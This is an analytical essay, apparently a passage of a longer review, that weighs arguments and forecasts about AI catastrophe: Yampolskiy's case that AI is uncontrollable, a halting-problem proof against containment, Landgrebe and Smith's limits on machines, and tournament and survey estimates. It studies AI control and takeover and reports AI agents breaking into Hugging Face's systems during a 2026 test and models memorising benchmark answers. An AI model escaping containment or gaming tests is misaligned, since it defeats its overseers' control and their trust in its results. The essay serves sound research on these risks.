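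A new reason to expect doom can raise its probability from 99.99% to 99.999% only if that reason is extremely strong. The increase cuts the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, so the new reason would have to give a 90% chance of doom by itself. A reason that gives a 20% chance of doom would lower survival only to 1 in 12,500. The reasons must also be independent, but most of them assume that somebody builds superintelligence.

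Yampolskiy told the same host that he could be wrong if his argument contains a mistake or if people decide to build only specialized tools. A figure of 99.99% leaves 1 chance in 10,000 for these two possibilities combined. Yet he also told Fridman that mathematicians have found errors in theorems they had accepted for hundreds of years. If that can happen to theorems, an argument about the future of AI deserves more than a 0.01% chance of error. If he allowed a 10% chance of error, and the risk in that case were 20%, his total would be 92%, which is very high but below near-certain doom.

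### Three things nobody can do

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, complains that researchers are trying to solve the control problem without having shown that it has a solution. He defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and he tries to show that it cannot be solved.

His case has three parts, which also form the title of his later book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. Nobody can fully explain a large neural network, because the only complete explanation is the network itself, which is too big for anyone to take in. Nobody can predict what a much smarter system will do, any more than squirrels could list the ways humans might kill them. And people can't reliably control a system they can neither explain nor predict.

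He is largely right about explanation and prediction, but less follows from this than he thinks. A mechanic can find a cut brake line without understanding everything about the car, and an incomplete explanation of a network might likewise reveal the one fault that matters. People can also sometimes foresee the result of actions that they can't foresee individually, as when they expect Stockfish to win a chess game without being able to predict its next move. Unpredictability also undermines his own estimate, because someone who can't tell what a superintelligence will do can't be 99.99% sure that it will destroy humanity.

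Yampolskiy studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself, because a solution for it would also cover easier cases. But failing to solve the worst case does not show that the easier ones cannot be solved. He accepts, for example, that engineers can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. He expects technology to force people to face the worst case eventually, but this is an unproven forecast about companies and governments.

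He adds that where human existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". That might be a good reason to refuse to build a machine with even a 1% chance of killing everyone, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the chance is 1% or 99%.

Yampolskiy quotes a strong objection from Yudkowsky, who warns that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every mind that anyone could design, so a single counterexample would refute it. In the same passage, Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that the problem has a solution but nobody will find it in time.

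### A harm checker that cannot exist

The best-known formal argument that a superintelligent machine cannot be controlled is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021). It builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer correctly for every program and input. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

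Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Assume that someone has a checker that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program on that input will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anybody.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
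4. The new program harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes.
6. Since T and I could have been anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So no such checker exists.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program that a computer can run and has at least one way of harming people. A perfect containment system would have to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. Such a system would need the checker, so it can't exist either. Rice's theorem, a related result, implies that no general procedure can even determine whether a program is superintelligent.

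### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that no single procedure can determine whether a program will run forever for every possible program. People can still settle the question for particular programs. For example, a program that prints one line and stops clearly will not run forever.

People can settle individual cases that no general method covers, but the difficulty rises very quickly, as an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues has since shown. They discuss "busy beavers", which are very simple programs that do as much as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify them. Among programs with five working states, the record holder stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but in 2016 researchers still could not prove that about 40 others would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case and proved that no five-state program runs longer before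 stopping. The problem is still open for six states, where some of the programs resemble famous unsolved problems in number theory.

Engineers can also choose to run only programs approved by a checker that can return "unsure". Such a checker can be right every time it approves a program, but it will reject many harmless ones, so programmers write code simple enough to pass. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, is based on this idea. Engineers already use it for systems such as train scheduling.

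Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this will help with superintelligence. They argue that a machine that could end epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the whole world and could not work under such tight restrictions. They may well be right, but this is a judgment about engineering and does not follow from the halting problem. Engineers might, for example, verify only a small program that limits what the machine can send out. A clever machine could still find something harmful to do within those limits, and computability theory cannot determine how often it would succeed.

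The theorem also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not lead to nuclear war, yet billions of people use phones without trouble. They say we cannot use computability theory to determine whether superintelligence will be safe in this practical sense. The theory shows only that people can't use one AI to guarantee "a null catastrophic risk" from another. That result is compatible with a risk of 0.001% or 99.99%.

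### A failure rate that never reaches zero

Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as perpetual motion. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he grants that engineers might verify a system to 99.9% and get closer by spending more, but says they will never reach 100%. He argues that even a tiny failure rate will eventually cause trouble if the system makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, and that losing humanity, unlike having a credit card stolen, would be permanent.

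At that speed, the system would make about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions in a hundred years. To keep the chance of any failure in that time to 1%, it could fail no more than about once in 3 × 10²⁰ decisions, a rate no engineer could demonstrate by testing.

But most failures are not catastrophes. A machine that controls half the economy might send a million parcels to the wrong address and correct the mistake the next day. The relevant rate counts only failures from which nobody can recover. If that rate stays constant, the risk grows over a century as follows.

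| Chance of an unrecoverable failure each year | Chance over 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 3% | 95% |
| 8.8% | 99.99% |

Yampolskiy is right that a small yearly risk can add up to a large one. But for the chance of irreversible disaster to reach 99.99% within a century, the yearly risk would have to be nearly 9% from the start, and higher if superintelligence arrives late in the century. No such figure follows from the halting problem or the size of neural networks.

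A risk that never reaches zero does not have to add up to certainty either. If the risk is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, it never disappears, but the total over all future time is only about 19%. The comparison with perpetual motion also fails, because conservation of energy forbids a machine that runs forever without fuel, while no known law prevents a machine's failure rate from falling.

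The real dispute, then, is whether the rate will fall, and Yampolskiy expects that it won't. He says that ten times as much computing power reliably produces a more capable system, but ten times as much money does not produce ten times as much safety. He could name ten breakthroughs in machine learning but would struggle to name equally important ones in safety. He also argues that a system that rewrites its own code may lose the properties that engineers verified. These are serious reasons for concern, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 add to them, because leading companies failed to contain systems far weaker than a superintelligence. But they are ordinary, uncertain reasons, and people can weigh them without any theorem.

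### Machines that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022 and a second edition in 2025. They defend its argument against critics in an essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

Landgrebe and Smith start from the claim that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings. A complex system, in their strict sense, evolves, constantly exchanges energy with its environment, changes its behavior with the context, and never settles into a fixed set of possible states. Mathematicians can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, and computers can only run mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer, however fast, will ever reproduce human intelligence, because nobody can supply the model it would need.

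The formal argument centers on a property called ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time in one case equals the average over many cases at one moment. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process without this property from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so average wealth across many gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss leaves a gambler with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5% a round. If many people each start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth rises to about $13,000 because of a few extremely lucky players, while the typical player ends with about 52 cents.

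Machine learning developers rely on a related assumption, that a system trained on a sample of data will do well on new data from the same source. Good results in training do not guarantee good results in kinds of situations that the sample did not contain. Landgrebe and Smith think human life always produces such situations, so no sample of it will ever be adequate.

The gambling example also exposes a weakness in the argument, because the game is non-ergodic yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems lack the game's regularity. Their case therefore depends on whether human life has too few recurring patterns for a machine to learn from. In a 2021 paper they argued that AI models could not emulate dialogue, because speakers keep creating new contexts and changing their intentions. ChatGPT appeared the next year, and millions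 of people now hold long conversations with chatbots. These chatbots emulate dialogue much more fully than the argument suggested they could, even if Landgrebe and Smith can still call the emulation partial.

The human brain is a further problem for the theory. Landgrebe and Smith hold that intelligence is the ability to respond well to new situations without any preparation, and that the human brain has this ability. As strict materialists, they also think it comes from a physical process. Evolution produced that process without a mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why training could not produce something with similar abilities, even if nobody ever models the brain.

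### Copying a brain, or fitting a function

Some critics reply that a computer can do whatever a brain does, because the brain is a physical system and a powerful enough computer can simulate any physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed the second premise as a principle in 1985. Landgrebe and Smith answer that it is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect copy of a brain would reproduce only one possible history and could not predict an open-ended world.

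The point about measurement is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but the point about prediction isn't. A person also lives through only one history and can't predict the world, so an exact copy would be just as intelligent as the original. In any case, the leading AI companies are training neural networks, not simulating particles.

Other critics cite theorems from 1989 showing that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith correctly respond that this shows only that a suitable network exists. Training might never produce it, and the theorems assume a fixed function while the world keeps changing. Mathematics doesn't settle the question, so it has to be settled by looking at what trained systems do.

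### The record to late 2026

AI companies usually present that evidence as benchmark scores, and Landgrebe and Smith have good reason to distrust those scores. Developers widely reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a selection from the 2,294 real programming problems in SWE-bench, and the best systems solved about 80% of it. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those results. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

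Memorized solutions make a model look better than it is, but many of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes it look worse. The audit therefore shows that the scores are unreliable, but it doesn't show that models can't program.

Landgrebe and Smith list other problems with benchmarks. Some commercial models could fill in incorrect answer options that researchers had hidden from them, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the test. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. But Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty benchmarks do not prove their thesis, since an ability can exist even if a particular test fails to measure it.

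They also make a prediction. If evaluators use material that was absent from training and keep renewing it, they say, machines will fail. Several results count against this:

- SWE-bench Pro, a harder test meant to resist memorization, appeared in September 2025. Leading models solved about 23% of its problems. That December OpenAI reported about 56% for GPT-5.2.
- In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the organizers had kept secret until the contest.
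- In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

OpenAI supplied two of these results itself, so they deserve some caution. Landgrebe and Smith could also reply that machines should do best in mathematics and programming because both have fixed rules. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is harder to explain this way, because the agents found their way through a real company's live systems, which nobody had set up as an exercise.

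On the other side, Landgrebe and Smith cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of the risks of deploying AI-written code. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The record so far does not show a machine that can do everything a person can. But the argument that such a machine can never be built rests mostly on the claim that machines cannot handle anything new, and the record makes that claim hard to believe.

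### Whether a catastrophe needs a human-like mind

Even a sound proof that machines can't match human intelligence would not show that catastrophe is nearly impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. But forecasts are good enough to guide flight routes and coastal evacuations, and a partial emulation of a virologist might be good enough to help design a virus. A virus doesn't need intelligence to cause a catastrophe; smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century.

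They also argue that machines will never have a will or consciousness. Yampolskiy calls it a big misconception that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous. An AI that people use as a weapon also doesn't need a will of its own, because the people using it supply the will.

The argument does bear on one kind of catastrophe, in which a machine takes power over humanity and keeps it. The machine would have to deal for years with wars, markets, elections and sabotage, and many of its problems would have no precedent. If machines handle unfamiliar situations badly, such a takeover is much less likely. Engineered pandemics would remain about as likely, and accidents could become more likely if people put an unreliable system in charge of weapons or power grids because it had done well in tests.

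### From "no guarantee" to a forecast

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee a powerful machine will behave well, and he forecasts that it will behave disastrously. Landgrebe and Smith make a similar argument about whether a trained machine will perform well in new situations, and they forecast that it never will. Both forecasts need a failure rate, but the mathematics shows only that success isn't guaranteed. Landgrebe and Smith's point about training also supports Yampolskiy's argument, because if good results on past data guarantee nothing in new situations, a system that behaved safely in every test may not stay safe. They can avoid his conclusion only by insisting that no such system will ever be very capable.

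Both arguments include a mechanism. Landgrebe and Smith argue that training data never cover enough of the world, and Yampolskiy argues that a fault will escape testing in a system too powerful for anyone to correct. The halting problem plays no causal part in Yampolskiy's mechanism, since the lack of a general method for classifying programs does not make a program harmful. To explain why the fault would be deadly, Yampolskiy needs something like Yudkowsky and Soares's account of how training produces the wrong aims.

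The best alternative to both arguments is the ordinary engineering view that people can make machines reliable enough without proof, as they do with aircraft. Landgrebe and Smith engage with their opponents in detail and concede a point that weakens their own case. Yampolskiy told Digital Disruption that he has heard no compelling argument against worrying. When told that some people are simply optimists, he called that bias, which answers a weak objection but doesn't address the engineering view.

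He has said he would lift a ban on superintelligence if developers could explain everything about a system's workings, predict its intermediate steps as well as its final goal, control it, verify it and communicate with it without ambiguity. He considers at least full explanation impossible, so in his view no system could meet these conditions. Years of good behavior would not satisfy him, because a system might be waiting or might change its mind later. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about fresh test material is easier to check. But they could still describe any success as another partial emulation, so they would need to name in advance a task that no machine will ever do.

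The two arguments also address different outcomes. Yampolskiy discusses extinction, endless suffering, life as zoo animals and the loss of meaningful work, the last of which need not be a catastrophe. Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will ever have general intelligence, but, like Pinker, they do not give a probability of catastrophe.

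## Numbers without a mechanism and a mechanism without a number: forecasters and the normal-technology view

Most quoted probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from forecasting tournaments and surveys, whose participants give a number and often only a short explanation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, instead explain at length why they expect people to stay in control of AI, but refuse to put a probability on catastrophe.

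### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on short-term questions, and 80 experts, most of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then argued in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams.

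Forecasting tournaments normally pay whoever turns out to be right, but they can't pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament that rewarded explanations, persuasion and changes of mind as well as forecasts. On long-run questions, participants scored better if they correctly predicted what the others would say. This gave them a reason to study opposing views, but someone can accurately predict a group's opinion and still be wrong about AI.

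*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports a median probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

The superforecasters' 0.38% falls within near-zero risk, but it covers only extinction, not a future in which people survive without any power. Their forecast rose to at least 1.5% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, so their optimism came partly from doubt that such AI would arrive by then.

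Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. In *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander wondered whether bad incentives could explain why both groups' estimates of extinction by AI were so far below his own 33%. Bad incentives might explain some careless answers, but they don't easily explain why the two groups' estimates, made under the same incentives, continued to differ by a factor of eight.

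### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what the two sides disagreed about. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, all domain experts, and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%.

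Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. Neither group moved much toward the other during the project.

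The skeptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard, that powerful AI would take a long time to change the world, and that people would respond to warnings along the way. They also wanted more than theoretical arguments before moving their estimates far from the historical rate of such disasters, which is zero. These reasons outline a mechanism that supports a low probability, but they don't explain why the figure should be 0.12% instead of 1% or 3%.

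The two groups gave much closer estimates when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many of the skeptics expected the worst trouble to come later, or to stop short of an existential catastrophe, so citing only their 0.12% as evidence that AI is safe omits part of their view.

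### What the forecasters got wrong by 2025

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

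| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events have much the same cause: language models improved faster than people expected. Together they count for little more than a single surprise, and a single surprise of this kind favors the experts by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1. If the events were unrelated, the results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1.

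The institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts on the short-run questions overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. In 2024, for instance, machines removed about 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air. The median forecast was 0.32 million tons among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

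The errors about AI matter more here because the superforecasters' estimate of the risk depended partly on their expectation of slow progress. A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance before it happened should now expect powerful AI sooner and, by her own earlier reasoning, raise her estimate of extinction risk. How much she should raise it is unclear, because taking over the world would require far more than solving Olympiad problems.

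### The same panel, two different worlds

The institute now surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, every few months. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. It described two paths for AI up to 2030 rather than asking for a single number. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one, AI equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

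The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The figures for 2030 are 0.08% and 1%. The more and less optimistic forecasters agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. The more optimistic ones expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

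Combining the 2% and the 10% into a single risk estimate requires a probability of rapid progress. In an earlier wave of the panel, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched the rapid scenario. Using that figure as the probability of rapid progress would give a combined risk of about 4%, but it is a forecast of how panelists will answer. The Forecasting Research Institute stopped describing the 23% as a plain probability after the blogger titotal objected, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

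Definitions can change a risk estimate even more than scenarios do. For a 2026 study, researchers asked 272 people with experience in AI research, policy or risk to rate 24 kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how they chose the participants. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that these experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Those probabilities are more than ten times the institute's 1% for the same year, but a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of privacy. Hardly any such catastrophe would permanently disempower humanity, so the study is not evidence for either endpoint view.

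### What AI researchers answer

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

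AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% on the same question. When the researchers combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less.

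Near-zero risk is therefore a common opinion among AI researchers, while near-certain doom is rare. In the 2023 survey, no more than about one in 20 respondents gave a probability above 70%. These results don't make either position more defensible, because the survey didn't require respondents to explain their answers or defend them against a colleague.

The answers also depend on the wording. The published version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was put. Wording affects estimates of timing even more. In December 2024 researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is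 largely a set of tasks, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. This could bias estimates of the danger in either direction, because someone who expects very capable AI could find that reassuring or frightening. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few people at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to.

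Interviews with company staff do not fill that gap. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers 12 conversations the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

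Some of these estimates move easily. At Harvard in March 2026, an audience heard Soares summarize the case for doom in about 13 minutes, then heard a longer conversation in which Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose among broad ranges. Among those who had heard little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

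These people had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their 50% is weak evidence of what the public thinks. The contrast with the tournament is more informative, because many newcomers changed their estimates within an hour, while people who had already worked out a position did not change theirs in four months. A newcomer's estimate may depend mainly on which argument she heard last.

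### 241 language models

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning setting. In the resulting paper, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), the median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

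Close agreement among these models is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 independent experts would be. Developers train the models on much the same text, which includes surveys of AI researchers and newspaper articles about them, and then adjust the models' answers by similar methods. In 18% of cases, the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

If the errors in n estimates all have a correlation of r with one another, averaging the estimates reduces error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models would be equivalent to about two independent judges. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it may well be higher than 0.5.

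The median of 10% matches the researchers' median from December 2024. Most of the models came out before AI Impacts published that result, so they probably did not copy it. Ten percent is also a popular round number. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", though he added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

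Kauk found that the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Simple copying would not obviously produce this pattern, but he does not claim that the higher estimates are better informed, since the more expensive models may just have absorbed different text. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, as one would expect if the models were reproducing a number instead of working one out. Users who ask a chatbot about the risk will get a moderate figure that varies little and may conclude that experts agree, although human answers to the same question varied five times as much.

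### Why AI might stay normal

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own account in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". In their sense, a normal technology can still be important. They compare AI with electricity, which transformed industry but took decades to do it, because factory owners had to rebuild their plants and reorganize the work before electric motors paid off.

The normal-technology view starts from the claim that AI spreads slowly. A laboratory can invent a method in months, but others must then turn it into products, and hospitals, banks and governments must learn to use them. Regulation and caution slow this further where a mistake can kill someone. People therefore have time to discover faults while the damage is still small.

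Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. A hospital might first let a program suggest drug doses to a doctor, then let it set doses for a few safe drugs, and give it wider authority only after years of good results. The hospital can also limit the program's access, log its actions and install a way to shut it off. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work. In their view, stories about a runaway AI usually assume that somebody gives it great power without taking any of these steps.

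Proponents of the normal-technology view expect some failures to get through, so they want society to be resilient. Spam filters and trained staff can stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it, whereas a rule against AI writing one is hard to enforce. For the same reason, they favor better computer security and disease surveillance over attempts to restrict access to powerful models.

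This is a real mechanism, and each part has historical support. The weakest part is the step from slow diffusion to safety, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not limit what an AI can do inside the company that built it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, about 700 of roughly 1,200 according to SMARTmania, were taking part in an internal test, and nobody had deployed them. Human control also failed there for a time, but resilience did better, since Hugging Face noticed the intrusion.

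Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the break-in caused limited harm and led to tighter precautions, as their account predicts. But Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a first failure that humanity would not survive, and we can learn little about that from experience with electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor have expressly declined to choose a figure for the risk, so they don't belong under near-zero risk. Their arguments, like Pinker's, would fit a risk of 0.1% or, if the controls might fail, 3%.

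### Three ways to defend a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor explained the refusal in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 and republished in 2026. They argue that politicians trust estimates of AI extinction risk too much because the estimates appear to come from a tested method, when no such method exists. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. Nor do they accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They see only three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic.

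Induction relies on past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different group might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

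Deduction relies on a theory, such as the physics used to estimate the risk from asteroids. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and future machines will behave.

The remaining method is subjective judgment, in which a forecaster considers everything she knows and names a probability. People reasonably trust estimates from a forecaster with a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that no forecaster has a record on events like an AI catastrophe.

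The criticism applies less to a tree that divides the question than to one with a single node for the overall risk, because researchers can test some of the parts on existing systems. But extending the results to much stronger systems still takes judgment, and that judgment determines whether the answer is 1% or 50%. Dividing the question does at least show where the guesswork is.

### Deciding without a number

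Defenders of estimates reply that governments cannot avoid probabilities, since any decision implies one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $20 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that legislators count as a $100 trillion loss. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.04%, because halving a 0.04% risk of losing $100 trillion is worth $20 billion. Legislators who reject the rule only because of its cost are acting as if the risk were lower than that.

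Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on an unstated probability. They point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasion, and clearly think governments are right. But there is no reference class for alien invasions and no theory of them, so Narayanan and Kapoor seem willing to treat some unprecedented dangers as very improbable on judgment alone.

Their better argument is that the state, in a liberal democracy, should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company that has to stop publishing its models is entitled to a reason, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is a poor one. That can hold even if every legislator privately has an estimate. But the principle also burdens people who think AI could kill them, since they never agreed to that risk.

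They want governments to prefer policies that would be useful across a wide range of estimates, and this often works. In the example, the 0.04% threshold is lower than both the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, so both groups should support the rule without settling which is right. But if a pause in AI development cost $2 trillion and also halved the risk, the threshold would be 4%, and the two groups would disagree. A government must either impose the pause or not, so in practice it sides with one of the groups.

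One response to Hanania's article argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. This holds for the cheap rule in the example but not for the expensive pause. Another response identifies a common mistake in using low forecasts. Some optimists may give a low figure because they expect governments to regulate AI, and if so, their forecast is not an argument against regulation.

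### Can a good record stand in for a mechanism?

People listen to superforecasters about AI because their forecasts on other subjects have been accurate. Before the 2022 tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that indicate long-term outcomes.

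The scoring rules are part of the difficulty. Many tournaments use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, her error worsens her score by (q − p)² on average. Saying 60% when the truth is 50% worsens it by 0.01. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.01% worsens it by only about 0.0001, although she has overstated the probability a hundredfold. A forecaster can therefore win tournaments for years while being badly wrong about very rare events.

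Exposing the error would take a great many rare events. If the superforecasters gave each of 100 independent dangers a 0.38% chance, the experts gave each 3%, and none happened, the result would favor the superforecasters by about 14 to 1. That would be good evidence, but with AI there is only one case to observe.

The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks. The most accurate quarter were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. Only 38 questions had been resolved, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

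A good forecasting record still suggests that a person pays attention to base rates and doesn't get carried away by a good story, and both habits are useful for thinking about AI. The institute also got considerably more accurate forecasts by taking the median of the tournament participants' answers. These are reasons to ask superforecasters about the parts of the problem that resemble what they are good at, such as when a system will reach a certain ability or whether a government will pass a certain law.

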